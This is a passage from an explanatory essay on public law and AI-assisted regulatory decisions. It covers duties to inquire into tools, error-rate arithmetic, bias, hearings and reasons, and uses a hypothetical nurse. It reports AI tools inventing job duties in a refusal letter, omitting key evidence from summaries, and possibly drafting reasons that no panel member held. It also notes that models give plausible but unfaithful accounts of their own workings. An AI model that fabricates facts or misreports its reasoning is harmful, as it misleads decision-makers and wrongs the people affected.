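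Huq (2026) says in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, that the limits the judges set in that case matter for AI. The public body has the main say in what to look into and how far to go. A claimant can't win by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, a standard known as *Wednesbury* after a 1948 case. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

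*Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019), an immigration case that Huq also cites, is more helpful to claimants. The Court of Appeal repeated that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. Few discretions are wider than deciding whether someone is of good character or fit to practise. So the nurse who gave the wrong dose could argue that her regulator needed to be well informed, and the regulator could reply that it is allowed to leave many useful questions unasked.

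### Inquiring into the tool

In *Tameside* the minister lacked information about the case in front of him. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority must also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. An official who relies on a risk score treats it as information, and the score's value depends on the tool's data, its design and how well it was tested.

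A tool can be reliable but unsuitable for a particular decision. Suppose the vendor designed the score on which the nurse was rated 82 out of 100 to predict which complaints would take longest to investigate. It might do that very reliably and still be unsuitable for deciding whether to suspend her during the investigation. According to Huq, how much an authority has to find out depends on the legislation and on how heavily it relies on the system. A score used only to order the queue would need less checking than one that triggers applications for interim orders.

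Lord Sales, the Supreme Court justice whose views on delegation came up earlier, had made a similar suggestion a year before. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, said that courts could use a *Tameside*-style duty to require "reasonable examination of the risks of bias" in a system that an authority chooses. He also listed what courts should check that the human decision-maker considered:

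- whether the data going into the system has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurate the system is in live use
- how much weight belongs to factors that the system leaves out
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

Accuracy in live use may look like a technical matter for the vendor, but an official who misunderstands it will misread almost every result.

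### What "90% accurate" means

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a licence and 200 of them (2%) are unsuitable. A tool correctly classifies 90% of the suitable applicants and 90% of the unsuitable ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any tool that looks for something rare.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Suitable | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
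| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 180 of the 200 unsuitable applicants, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,800 suitable ones, or 980 people. Of the 1,160 people it flags, only 180, or 15.5%, are unsuitable.

A flagged applicant is far more likely to be suitable than unsuitable, but an official who knows only that the tool is 90% accurate will probably assume a 90% chance that the applicant is unsuitable. If the official refuses everyone with a flag, 980 suitable people lose the chance to practise. Even an official who reads each file may start by wrongly presuming that a flagged applicant is unsuitable and expect the applicant to prove otherwise.

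A flag raises the chance that an applicant is unsuitable from 2% to 15.5%, which is a good reason to read that file first but far too weak to justify refusing a licence. Only about one in 442 unflagged applicants is unsuitable, but if staff stop reading those files, 20 unsuitable people will get licences, and nobody will find out until something goes wrong.

A vendor can make the tool look much better, without lying, by testing it on a sample in which half the applicants are unsuitable. Nine out of ten flags will then be correct. With the same error rates, the tool will produce mostly false alarms when the regulator uses it on real applicants. For half the flags to be correct among these 10,000 applicants, the tool would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the suitable ones. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of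 applicants.

An official can read the nurse's score of 82 out of 100 as an 82% chance that the complaint is serious only if somebody has checked that about 82% of complaints with that score turn out to be serious. Otherwise, the score only shows where the complaint falls on the vendor's scale.

### How closely should a court look?

Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks an official's duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is good enough, and suggests that courts instead review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

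Huq agrees that officials may have to find out more. He sees no need for courts to change their threshold for intervening, because facts about the tool become central to a rational decision once an authority relies on it substantially. He therefore disagrees with Craig mainly about the test judges should apply.

If the regulator had asked the vendor nothing and refused everyone with a flag, it would probably lose under either test. The choice of test matters more if it had obtained only the 90% figure and a reference from a satisfied customer. Under *Wednesbury*, the judge would ask whether any reasonable regulator could have been content with that, and a good barrister could argue that public bodies routinely buy software on such assurances. A judge applying a more searching test could hold that the regulator should have asked how many flags would be wrong. Huq's approach is easier for a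 court to adopt because it needs no new law, but Craig's doubt seems justified in this case because the regulator knew something about the tool but not its error rate among flagged applicants, which mattered most.

The gap between them narrows if courts already scrutinise decisions more closely when more is at stake. Three barristers take that view in the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for a campaign group about two tools the UK Home Office uses in asylum cases. One summarises interviews with asylum seekers and the other searches information about the countries they fled. Based on what was publicly known, the barristers did not think officials were delegating their decisions to the tools. But they concluded that the Home Office had a "heightened" duty to inquire, because a wrong decision can send someone back to persecution.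 In their view, it had to measure how often the tools were wrong, assess their effect on the quality of decisions, check for discrimination, consider alternatives and keep monitoring after launch.

In the pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, but the Home Office did not publish how it defined inaccurate. For the search tool, the only published measure was how confident users felt, which does not measure accuracy. The Home Office responded that officials must still review the full interview transcript. The barristers accepted that no problem arises if officials properly consider all the original material, but they found no clear guidance or technical check to ensure that officials do. The barristers were advising a critic of the policy, and a court might be less demanding of a body that decides about licences. But losing a profession is serious enough to make the same list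 a sensible starting point for a regulator.

The definition of "inaccurate" would matter a great deal to the nurse. Every sentence in the four-page summary of her case could be true even though it omits the pharmacist's email about the nearly identical boxes. A test for false statements alone would pass that summary. To catch omissions, the regulator would need people to read a sample of files in full, list the points that matter and check whether the summaries include them.

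### Bias in law and in statistics

Lawyers and statisticians use the word "bias" for different things, and a regulator that checks for one can easily miss the other.

The legal rule against bias concerns the decision-maker. A panel member who owns a nursing agency that competes with the nurse's employer must stand down, even if they have never made an unfair decision. Sales quotes a broad judicial definition, under which bias can include anything that might distort a decision-maker's judgment or keep it from being objective. The rule protects confidence in the process, so the nurse doesn't have to prove that the panel member's interest changed the result.

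Statistical bias is a pattern of error across many cases. A tool may wrongly flag nurses who trained abroad twice as often as those who trained at home, even though it has no financial interest in the outcome and no grudge against them. Neither a single nurse's file nor a panel member's declaration of interests will reveal this pattern, so someone has to compare the tool's errors across groups.

A nurse challenging a statistically biased tool seems more likely to succeed by arguing discrimination or a breach of the duty to inquire than by relying on the legal rule against bias. The definition of bias that Sales quotes is wide enough to support an argument under that rule, since a skewed score could distort a panel's judgment. But the rule developed to deal with people's interests and loyalties, and it fits a score awkwardly.

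Statistical bias also has more than one meaning. An agency might use the same tool, right 90% of the time for everyone, on two groups of applicants. If 4% of the first group are unsuitable, 27% of its flags will be correct. If only 1% of the second group are unsuitable, the figure falls to 8%. The tool wrongly flags a tenth of the suitable people in each group, so in that sense it treats them equally. Yet a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group, and an official who gives every flag the same weight will be unfair to that group. A vendor that calls its product unbiased should have to say whether it compared how often suitable people are flagged or how often flags are correct.

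### The police force that had not checked

The leading English case on checking software for discrimination is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police was testing a system that compared faces in live camera footage with a watchlist and alerted officers to any match. The officers then decided what to do. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the use of the system and won, partly on privacy grounds and partly under the public sector equality duty. That duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims. The duty also applies to professional regulators in Britain when they carry out public functions.

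The Court of Appeal said the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by treating the matter as settled because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The duty is meant to make authorities find out whether it is. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, reads the case as imposing a continuing duty to take positive steps to inquire.

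The police had relied on what the judges called a "human failsafe", since two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument for three reasons. The equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, so a safeguard on outcomes was irrelevant. People also make mistakes, particularly in recognising strangers. Finally, human checking did not address the complaint that the police had never obtained information on possible bias in their software. A regulator therefore could not meet the duty merely by having a person approve each result.

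A police officer had also reviewed deployments that produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 34% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 18% of those for women. A number of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlist with very generic faces. Of the false alerts, 98.5% were for people recorded as "white north European". The officer concluded that he had seen no bias based on gender or ethnicity.

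The judges replied that he had the wrong statistics. He knew who had triggered an alert but not who else had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted those images almost at once to protect privacy. Without knowing the makeup of the crowd, he couldn't compare the rates of false alerts between groups. If 99.5% of the crowd was white, everyone else was about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert, but if 90% was white, everyone else was much less likely to trigger one. The gap between men and women is just as hard to interpret, because it could arise from there being fewer women on the watchlist, even if the software misread men's and women's faces equally often.

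A regulator is in a better position than the police were because it keeps a file on every applicant, flagged or not, and can work out how often the tool flags each group. Finding the unsuitable applicants the tool missed is harder. In the invented example, staff would have to examine about 442 unflagged applications to find one.

The court thought that gathering information was, if anything, more important before or during a trial of a tool, and did not accept that a trial deserves more leeway. It accepted that the duty "does not require the impossible", and an authority that has looked into the question rigorously may decide for itself how much weight to give the answer. But the judges concluded that the police had not done all they reasonably could. This test is stricter than the one in *Plantagenet Alliance*, where an authority fails only if no reasonable body would have stopped inquiring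 when it did. So a British regulator that never checks its tool for racial bias is probably easier to challenge than one that never learns that five out of six flags are wrong.

### Learning from complaints

Even a regulator that tests its tool may test it against skewed records. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a UK government blog post, identifies historical inequalities in the training data as the most common explanation for biased algorithms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, includes among its examples prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

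Complaint records can mislead because not everyone who makes a mistake attracts a complaint. Imagine two groups of 10,000 nurses, one trained at home and the other abroad. In each group, 100 nurses make a serious error in a year. Employers report 30 of the home-trained nurses and 60 of the others, perhaps because managers deal with more of the first group's errors informally. The regulator's records then show that nurses trained abroad are twice as likely to be the subject of a complaint, even though they are no more likely to make a serious error.

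A tool that learns from these records to predict complaints will give nurses who trained abroad higher scores. Testing it on another year's complaints will not expose the problem, because the same employers made those reports too. Removing the country of training from the data may not help much either, since a nurse's employer, type of contract or shift pattern can reveal nearly the same thing. If high scores lead to closer investigation, staff will find more wrongdoing among the nurses they examine most closely, and next year's records will seem to confirm the scores.

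The effect of uneven reporting on a tool's scores depends on what the tool is trained to predict. If employers report nurses who trained abroad for more trivial matters than they report other nurses for, investigators will close more of those complaints without action. A tool trained on investigation results could then give such complaints lower scores, while one trained on the number of complaints gives them higher scores. An official therefore needs to know what the tool predicts as well as how often it is right. The regulator can start by comparing each group's share of referrals with its share of the register, then check how many of each group's referrals led to a finding. Neither comparison proves bias, because groups may work in different jobs and investigators have biases too. But a large difference that nobody can explain would be a good reason not to train a tool on those records.

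The Home Office once used a "streaming tool" that gave visa applications risk ratings. After a legal challenge, it agreed in 2020 to stop using the tool, while denying that it discriminated. The UK Human Rights Blog reported that the Home Office said it would not take nationality into account until it had redesigned the process. No court ruled on whether the tool was biased.

### When the vendor won't tell

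Many officials would object that they can't make these inquiries because vendors keep their systems secret. They would be partly right. A small regulator has little power over a large software company, and nobody can fully explain why a modern AI model gives a particular answer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, when those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

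In *Bridges* the vendor said that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. An expert for Bridges replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The Court of Appeal did not decide who was right. It said that the vendor's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the police to fulfil their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police had also obtained the vendor's evidence only after Bridges sued.

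Otherwise, the person affected would have to test the tool. The nurse sees only her own score, so she could hardly detect a pattern across thousands of cases. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat the case as being about who should do the testing, and they welcome the court's guidance.

A regulator can learn a lot about a tool without seeing its source code or training data. It can run the tool on old cases that experienced staff have reassessed without seeing its scores, and count its errors. It can also submit a nurse's file twice, changing only the name or country of training, and see whether the score differs. For a general-purpose language model, these tests would probably reveal more than a description of the training data would. The regulator needs a contract that allows such tests, which is much easier to get before it has paid.

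The Open Rights Group opinion records that the Home Office refused to tell campaigners what data had trained the asylum tools, calling it "proprietary information of the organisations who created them". The refusal meant that outsiders couldn't check the data, though the Home Office may itself have inquired. Sales suggests that courts hearing such disputes let a restricted group see confidential material, as they already do in intellectual property cases. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would require the authority to explain how its system works, since it has the information.

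Even careful testing will leave some gaps. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants trained in one country, about four of them would be unsuitable at the overall rate, which is too few to show how often the tool misses unsuitable applicants who trained there. The other 196 are enough for a rough estimate of how often it wrongly flags suitable ones. Test results also go out of date. The vendor in *Bridges* typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and a regulator would have to test each new version.

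## The right to be heard and to be given reasons

A regulator treats a nurse unfairly if she never learns the case against her, even if the right people make the decision and the regulator has tested its software carefully. Administrative fairness gives her a right to know that case and answer it before anyone decides. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) describes the point of this right as keeping the state from deciding in a vacuum. Often she also has a right to reasons afterwards, so that she can see whether the decision-makers considered what she told them.

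### What a livelihood adds

How much procedure fairness demands depends on what is at stake. The leading Canadian case is *Baker v Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman who had overstayed a visitor's visa, had worked in Canada for years and had four children born there. Immigration officials refused to let her stay. The Supreme Court of Canada listed five things that affect how much fairness a decision-maker owes:

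- how closely the process resembles a court's
- the legislation behind the decision, including whether it offers an appeal
- how important the decision is to the person
- any legitimate expectation that the person had about the procedure
- the procedure that the body itself chose, where the law leaves it a choice

Most of these factors help a nurse who faces discipline. A disciplinary hearing resembles a trial, and the Court quoted an earlier judge's statement that "a high standard of justice" is necessary when someone may lose the right to work in a profession. Her right of appeal counts slightly against her, because the Court thought that fairness requires more when the law offers no appeal.

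Legitimate expectations could give a regulator's own AI policy some legal weight. Falco suggests that people may legitimately expect human oversight of decisions about them, though he notes that no court has tested this. The argument should be easier to make against a regulator that has publicly promised that people decide its cases. The expectation would protect only the procedure, so the nurse could insist on a human decision but not on a favourable one.

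American courts use a test from *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. Eldridge lost, partly because the medical evidence was mostly in writing and he could have a full hearing later. In *Barry v Barchi* (1979), the Court held that a state could immediately suspend the licence of a harness-racing trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, but had to offer him a prompt hearing afterwards.

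The *Mathews* test includes the risk of error, so a tool's error rate can support a legal argument. If checks show that one AI summary in ten omits something important, a court would have good reason to require the regulator to send the nurse her four-page summary and give her a week to correct it. Doing so would take very little effort and catch many of those omissions. If the regulator believes she may harm a patient tonight, it has a much better case for acting before she responds, as long as she can respond soon afterwards.

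### What a summary leaves out and what it adds

Suppose the nurse explains in her written submissions that the boxes were nearly identical and points to the pharmacist's email, but the tool leaves both out of its four-page summary. If the case examiners read only the summary, nobody with power over her licence has heard her explanation.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) applies an Australian ruling on a human decision-maker, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), to AI. A statute required a minister to consider representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, and he relied on a summary of key representations. Justice Kiefel held that "a mere summary" could not suffice, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. Justice Burchett accepted that other people could help the minister find out what the documents contained,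 but said he had to know the contents and judge their worth himself.

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that a minister must read every page of a long file. In a later case, *Carrascalao*, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. He thinks decision-makers must carefully consider the core arguments and any supporting points that could settle the case. On that approach, the case examiners could use a summary to find their way through the 600 pages of evidence, but would have to read the nurse's submissions and the email.

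An AI tool can also add false information to a case. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a research fellow at McMaster University when Canada's immigration department refused her permanent residence in February 2026. The refusal letter stated that her job duties did not match the work experience she had claimed (Powell, 2026). AI had invented duties for her that included "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*. The department disclosed in the letter that it had used generative AI, but said that an officer had verified the content and that AI had not made the decision. Either nobody had checked the duties, or the person who checked did not notice that an immunologist was unlikely to build robot panels.

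An officer could have caught that mistake by comparing the letter with Adé's file, but comparison does not help when the added fact is true. In *Kane v University of British Columbia* (1980), the source of the remark about a high standard of justice, a university president had suspended a professor for misusing the university's computers. The professor appealed to the board of governors. The president sat on the board and gave it further facts after the professor had left. The Supreme Court of Canada quashed the board's decision because those facts might have harmed the professor's case, and it did not require proof that they had changed the result. If a tool searches old records and gives the panel a report that the nurse made a similar error six years ago, the panel is in the same position as that board, even if the report is true.

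A vague hint of an official's concerns would not be enough. In a case about a suspicious job offer, Canada's Federal Court criticised earlier rulings that let immigration officers disclose only the "gist" of their concerns about misrepresentation. Officers may take these rulings as permission to disclose almost nothing.

Whether a later human reading repairs the damage therefore depends on the defect:

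| Defect | Does the panel repair it by reading the whole file before deciding? |
|---|---|
| The summary omits the pharmacist's email | Yes, if the members are still open to changing their minds |
| The summary invents an earlier error | Usually, because the file contains no trace of one |
| The tool adds a true fact from outside the file | No, the nurse must have a chance to answer it |
| The nurse has not seen a score that influences the panel | No, for the same reason |
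| The email never reached the file | No, someone has to go and find it |

Reading the file corrects the panel's knowledge, but the nurse still can't answer something she hasn't seen. Seeing it after the decision helps her much less, since she may then have to persuade a court, and courts do not always set aside unfair decisions. *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which the court agreed that officials had denied people a fair procedure but found that those people's submissions would not have changed the decision. A regulator would struggle to argue that the nurse's submissions about the boxes would have made no difference, because the boxes bear directly on how far she was to blame.

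### What reasons are for

*Baker* also established that Canadian decision-makers must sometimes give written reasons, particularly when a decision matters a great deal to someone. *Selecting a Standard of Review*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, proposes that the law now recognise a general duty to give reasons. Disciplinary panels normally have to give them even without such a duty.

The leading case on what reasons must contain is *Canada v Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The Supreme Court found the decision unreasonable and restated how courts should review official decisions. A decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The reasoning must be logical, fit the law and the evidence, and address the person's central arguments. Where the consequences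 are severe, the reasons "must reflect the stakes".

So a panel could not suspend the nurse just by stating that it had considered all the evidence and found her fitness to practise impaired. It would have to explain why the nearly identical boxes did or did not excuse her. *Vavilov* was a judicial review, whereas many professionals have a statutory appeal. According to *2025 developments in administrative law relevant to energy law and regulation*, however, appellate courts have suggested that *Vavilov*'s guidance on reasons applies to such appeals too.

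Reasons let the nurse judge whether to appeal and let a court check the decision. People are also more willing to accept even adverse decisions when authorities explain them in a way they can understand, according to research cited in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026). Writing reasons can improve the decision itself, as the Quebec judge pointed out in the arbitrator's case. The Supreme Court made a similar remark, which sanchom highlights in *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*.

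### Explaining a score and justifying a decision

Explaining how a tool produced a score does not give a reason for suspending anyone. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe for this distinction between how a decision came about and why someone made it.

Suppose the vendor explains that 40 of the nurse's 82 points came from the type of drug error, 25 from the fact that a hospital made the complaint and 17 from the night shift. That explains the whole score but gives no reason to think she is unsafe. She can still use it to object that working nights has nothing to do with her fitness. The panel would have to give a different kind of reason, for example that she skipped a routine check that would have caught the error whatever the boxes looked like, and she could dispute that with evidence.

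With a language model, even how it came to leave out the email is uncertain. If the panel asks the model why, it will produce a plausible answer that may not describe what happened inside it.

Standard forms can also make it hard to notice that the reasons for a decision are missing. Brandes examined 25 notices that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they had restricted content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample was small, and Brandes checked coding done by a language model. But a regulator's template could easily have the same gap if it had boxes for the rule, the sanction and the appeal deadline but none for why the regulator rejected the nurse's explanation.

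### Reasons that nobody thought

Panels usually decide first and write their reasons afterwards, but those reasons must still record the grounds on which the panel relied. As Brandes recounts, American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones.

Suppose the members suspended the nurse because she skipped the check, and the AI draft adds that she "showed little insight" into her error. Disciplinary decisions often contain that phrase, so a model could easily supply it. If no member thought so, the draft contains a ground they did not rely on, and someone has to remember the discussion well enough to remove it. The members could honestly come to agree with the phrase when they read the draft, before they issue the decision. They would then have to ask whether the nurse had been given a chance to respond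 to that criticism.

Invented legal authority is easier to catch. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports on *Horvath v Canada*, which the Federal Court decided in November 2026. A division of the Immigration and Refugee Board had stripped a man of refugee status over a harassment conviction in Hungary. In its reasons, it quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious non-political crime, but the court had never said that. Justice Angus Grant would have overlooked a forgotten citation, but this quotation appeared to settle the pivotal question, so he sent the case back.

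Nobody in *Horvath* alleged that AI was involved. The man's lawyer suspected carelessness, and the board pointed to its ban on AI in decisions. Grant found the reasons defective without needing to know who or what had produced the quotation.

Reasons can also be free of mistakes and still not reflect anyone's thinking. Robert Diab, a law professor, argues in *Vavilov and Generative AI* that such reasons could satisfy *Vavilov*. He points to experiments in which models given the parties' submissions and the relevant law produced persuasive, legally grounded reasons. Critics object that the true basis of an AI decision lies in opaque technical processes. Diab answers that *Vavilov* is about the cogency of the stated reasons, and that courts should hold AI to the same standard as people.

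Pasquale disagrees on two grounds. He argues first that a language model merely predicts the next word and has no felt experience of what a refusal does to someone. This is the weaker argument, because how a model generates text is little evidence of whether its reasons are sound, and a court reviewing reasons under *Vavilov* does not test whether the writer can feel. He also argues that the law requires the decision-maker to think about the case, as in *Tickner*, and this argument holds however good the models become.

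Diab and Pasquale could both be right, because they are answering different legal questions. One is whether the decision is reasonable, which a court judges from the reasons. The other is whether the panel gave any thought to the nurse's case, which is a question of fairness and of who decided. A decision with flawless written reasons could pass the first test and fail the second, and a court that sees only the document may have no way to tell. Brandes, who designed automatic checks for decision records, concedes that a false record passes all of them.

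### The Chinook cases

Canadian judges have often considered such arguments in cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers use. The government says that Chinook is not AI and does not make or recommend decisions, so the rulings are better evidence of how judges treat software in general than of how they would treat a language model.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused a work permit to a man who planned to start a lift and escalator business. The Federal Court dismissed his challenge. Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* quotes the judge as accepting that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", despite the government's denial. But an officer had made the decision, and the judge would ask only whether it was reasonable. To do otherwise, he said, would "elevate process over substance".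 This objection is odd because the complaint was about procedural fairness, which protects process for its own sake. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a thesis by an immigration lawyer, argues that courts fail to understand how these tools change the process, which weakens their review of both fairness and reasonableness.

The court followed *Haghshenas* in *Kumar* (2024), where an officer who refused a study permit had mentioned Chinook in the notes "without further explanation or context". HR Insider's *Is A Decision-Maker's Use Of AI Unfair?* describes that case and *Luk* (2024), in which a prospective student suggested that the initials on his refusal might belong to someone "filling in for the computer". The judge in *Luk* found no evidence of AI and added that AI assistance would not be unfair on its own. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports that by 2025, in *Pjetracaj*,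 the court was requiring "clear evidence" that Chinook had caused a problem.

Applicants have done much better by challenging the reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two successful cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook, and the judge found them illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly dealt with the applicant's study plan. The judge in that case did not blame Chinook, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

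*Mehrara* (2024) shows both halves of this pattern. Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer from Iran, wanted to take a management degree in Canada so that she could run a production business. She explained this in detail, but the officer doubted that the degree was a "logical progression" in her career. The Federal Court (2024) set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why that conclusion was preferable to Mehrara's evidence. Justice Battista rejected her arguments about Chinook as speculative. He also refused to drop the legal presumption that officers consider all the evidence, but noted that applicants can rebut it by showing that the reasons ignore something important.

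Mehrara wanted to see the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet, but each day the department deletes the material generated in Chinook. Battista did not need this material to decide her case, but he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially where a file contains risk indicators. Deletion is a bigger problem for other applicants, who need clear evidence of what the tool did when the department has destroyed the most obvious source of it.

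A later challenge based directly on the right to be heard also failed. In *Dhaliwal* (Federal Court, 2025), a man argued that using Chinook had led an officer to ignore his evidence, but he had submitted no evidence of his family ties in India, the point in question. Justice Grant, who later decided *Horvath*, said that failing to consider evidence is more a matter of reasonableness than of fairness, whatever technology the officer used.

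These rulings do not apply straightforwardly to the nurse, because visa applicants usually get less procedural protection than people who may lose their profession. Battista also relied on the fact that Chinook, at least in the version before him, did not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence", whereas the nurse's AI summary does. His reasoning would therefore help her if she asked to see the summary, provided the regulator had kept a copy.

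Records might also help an applicant challenge a refusal. In Daily Hive (2025), immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo described refusal reasons with the same timestamp as the processing of the application. A judge could reasonably ask the department to explain that match, which is more specific than a general complaint about software. It doesn't prove that nobody read the application, since an officer could have read it beforehand. The department told Daily Hive that AI makes no final decisions and that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

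### The European right to an explanation

European data protection law offers a more direct route to information: a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

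The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it must explain the procedure and principles it applied. If it claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine the material privately and decide how much the person may see. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The nurse might then learn that she would have scored 65 if she had made the same error on a day shift.

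That would explain only the score, so she would also need the panel's reasons. The right also applies only to automated decisions, and a regulator would reply that its panel made this one. She could partly answer that with an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. So the more heavily the case examiners relied on the 82, the stronger her claim to an explanation. In the UK, judges may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but do not have to follow it.

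Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to what the nurse needs. Brandes notes that it gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to learn the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Whether it would cover a licensing body's tool depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The case for AI help with reasons

People often write poor reasons without AI. Justice Grant called the officer's reasons in *Dhaliwal* "brief and rather boilerplate". Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?* notes that some adjudicators write extremely short reasons or copy most of them from one party's submissions, and argues for comparing AI with what people do now.

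Paul Daly, a Canadian legal scholar, calls himself "fairly optimistic" about AI in tribunals. In *New Paper* (2024), on his blog Administrative Law Matters, he reasons that tribunals have always existed to make decision-making more efficient and effective, and that AI could do the same. The potential uses he lists include drafting decisions, which is less ambitious than having AI make them.

On this more hopeful view, AI could make reasons clearer and fuller. A tool could put the panel's findings into plain English, compare the draft with the nurse's submissions and list any points the panel had not answered. Immigration judges in the UK have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can identify such omissions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The experts and barristers cited in the article, however, consider current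 models unreliable. Such a check might have alerted the officer in *Mehrara* that the decision did not address the study plan.

The nurse benefits only if the panel fills the gaps itself. If the tool reports that the draft doesn't mention the boxes and the members then discuss the boxes, she gets a better hearing as well as better reasons. If the tool writes a paragraph rejecting her explanation and the members leave it in, she gets only the appearance of a hearing. That could be worse for her than thin reasons, from which a court can at least see that something went wrong. Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara all won because the reasons in their cases were visibly inadequate.

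The hopeful view also assumes that the panel settles its findings before the tool starts drafting and spends the time saved reading the evidence. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, which Pasquale discusses, gives some reason to doubt this. A Google AI tool would recommend a ruling based on the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would review it, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly re-examine disputed evidence in that time. Experts also warned that a court could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant might be unable to get an error of fact corrected.

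A regulator could test whether AI help produces better reasons. People who know the files could read reasons written with and without AI, not knowing which were which, and count the unanswered arguments and unsupported statements in each.

Some judges are more cautious than Daly. Perry (2025), a federal judge in Australia, treats certain uses of generative AI in giving reasons as high-risk. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted after a judge's AI-written decision was found to contain fake cases. Judges there may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft reasons. With these limits, judges still get most of AI's help in making reasons clearer, but lose much of its help in making them fuller.

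### Telling the nurse about the AI

Canadian courts have not recognised a general right to know that a decision-maker used AI. In Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Daly writes that after *Mehrara* an applicant is entitled to learn "not much at all". He thinks sceptics would do better to file access-to-information requests and press for new legislation than to go to court. Since December 2023, the Federal Court has expected parties to disclose their own use of AI, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*. An applicant may therefore have to disclose that she used AI to prepare her court papers, even if the official whose decision she is challenging did not have to disclose using it.

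Some judges volunteer that they have used AI. In a 2025 tax case, *Evans v HMRC*, the English judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used it to summarise the documents, although Norton Rose Fulbright points out that official guidance for judges did not expressly require him to. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him as saying that he treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He thought the case suited AI because he was deciding it on paper and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. A panel hearing the nurse in person would often have to judge whether witnesses were honest.

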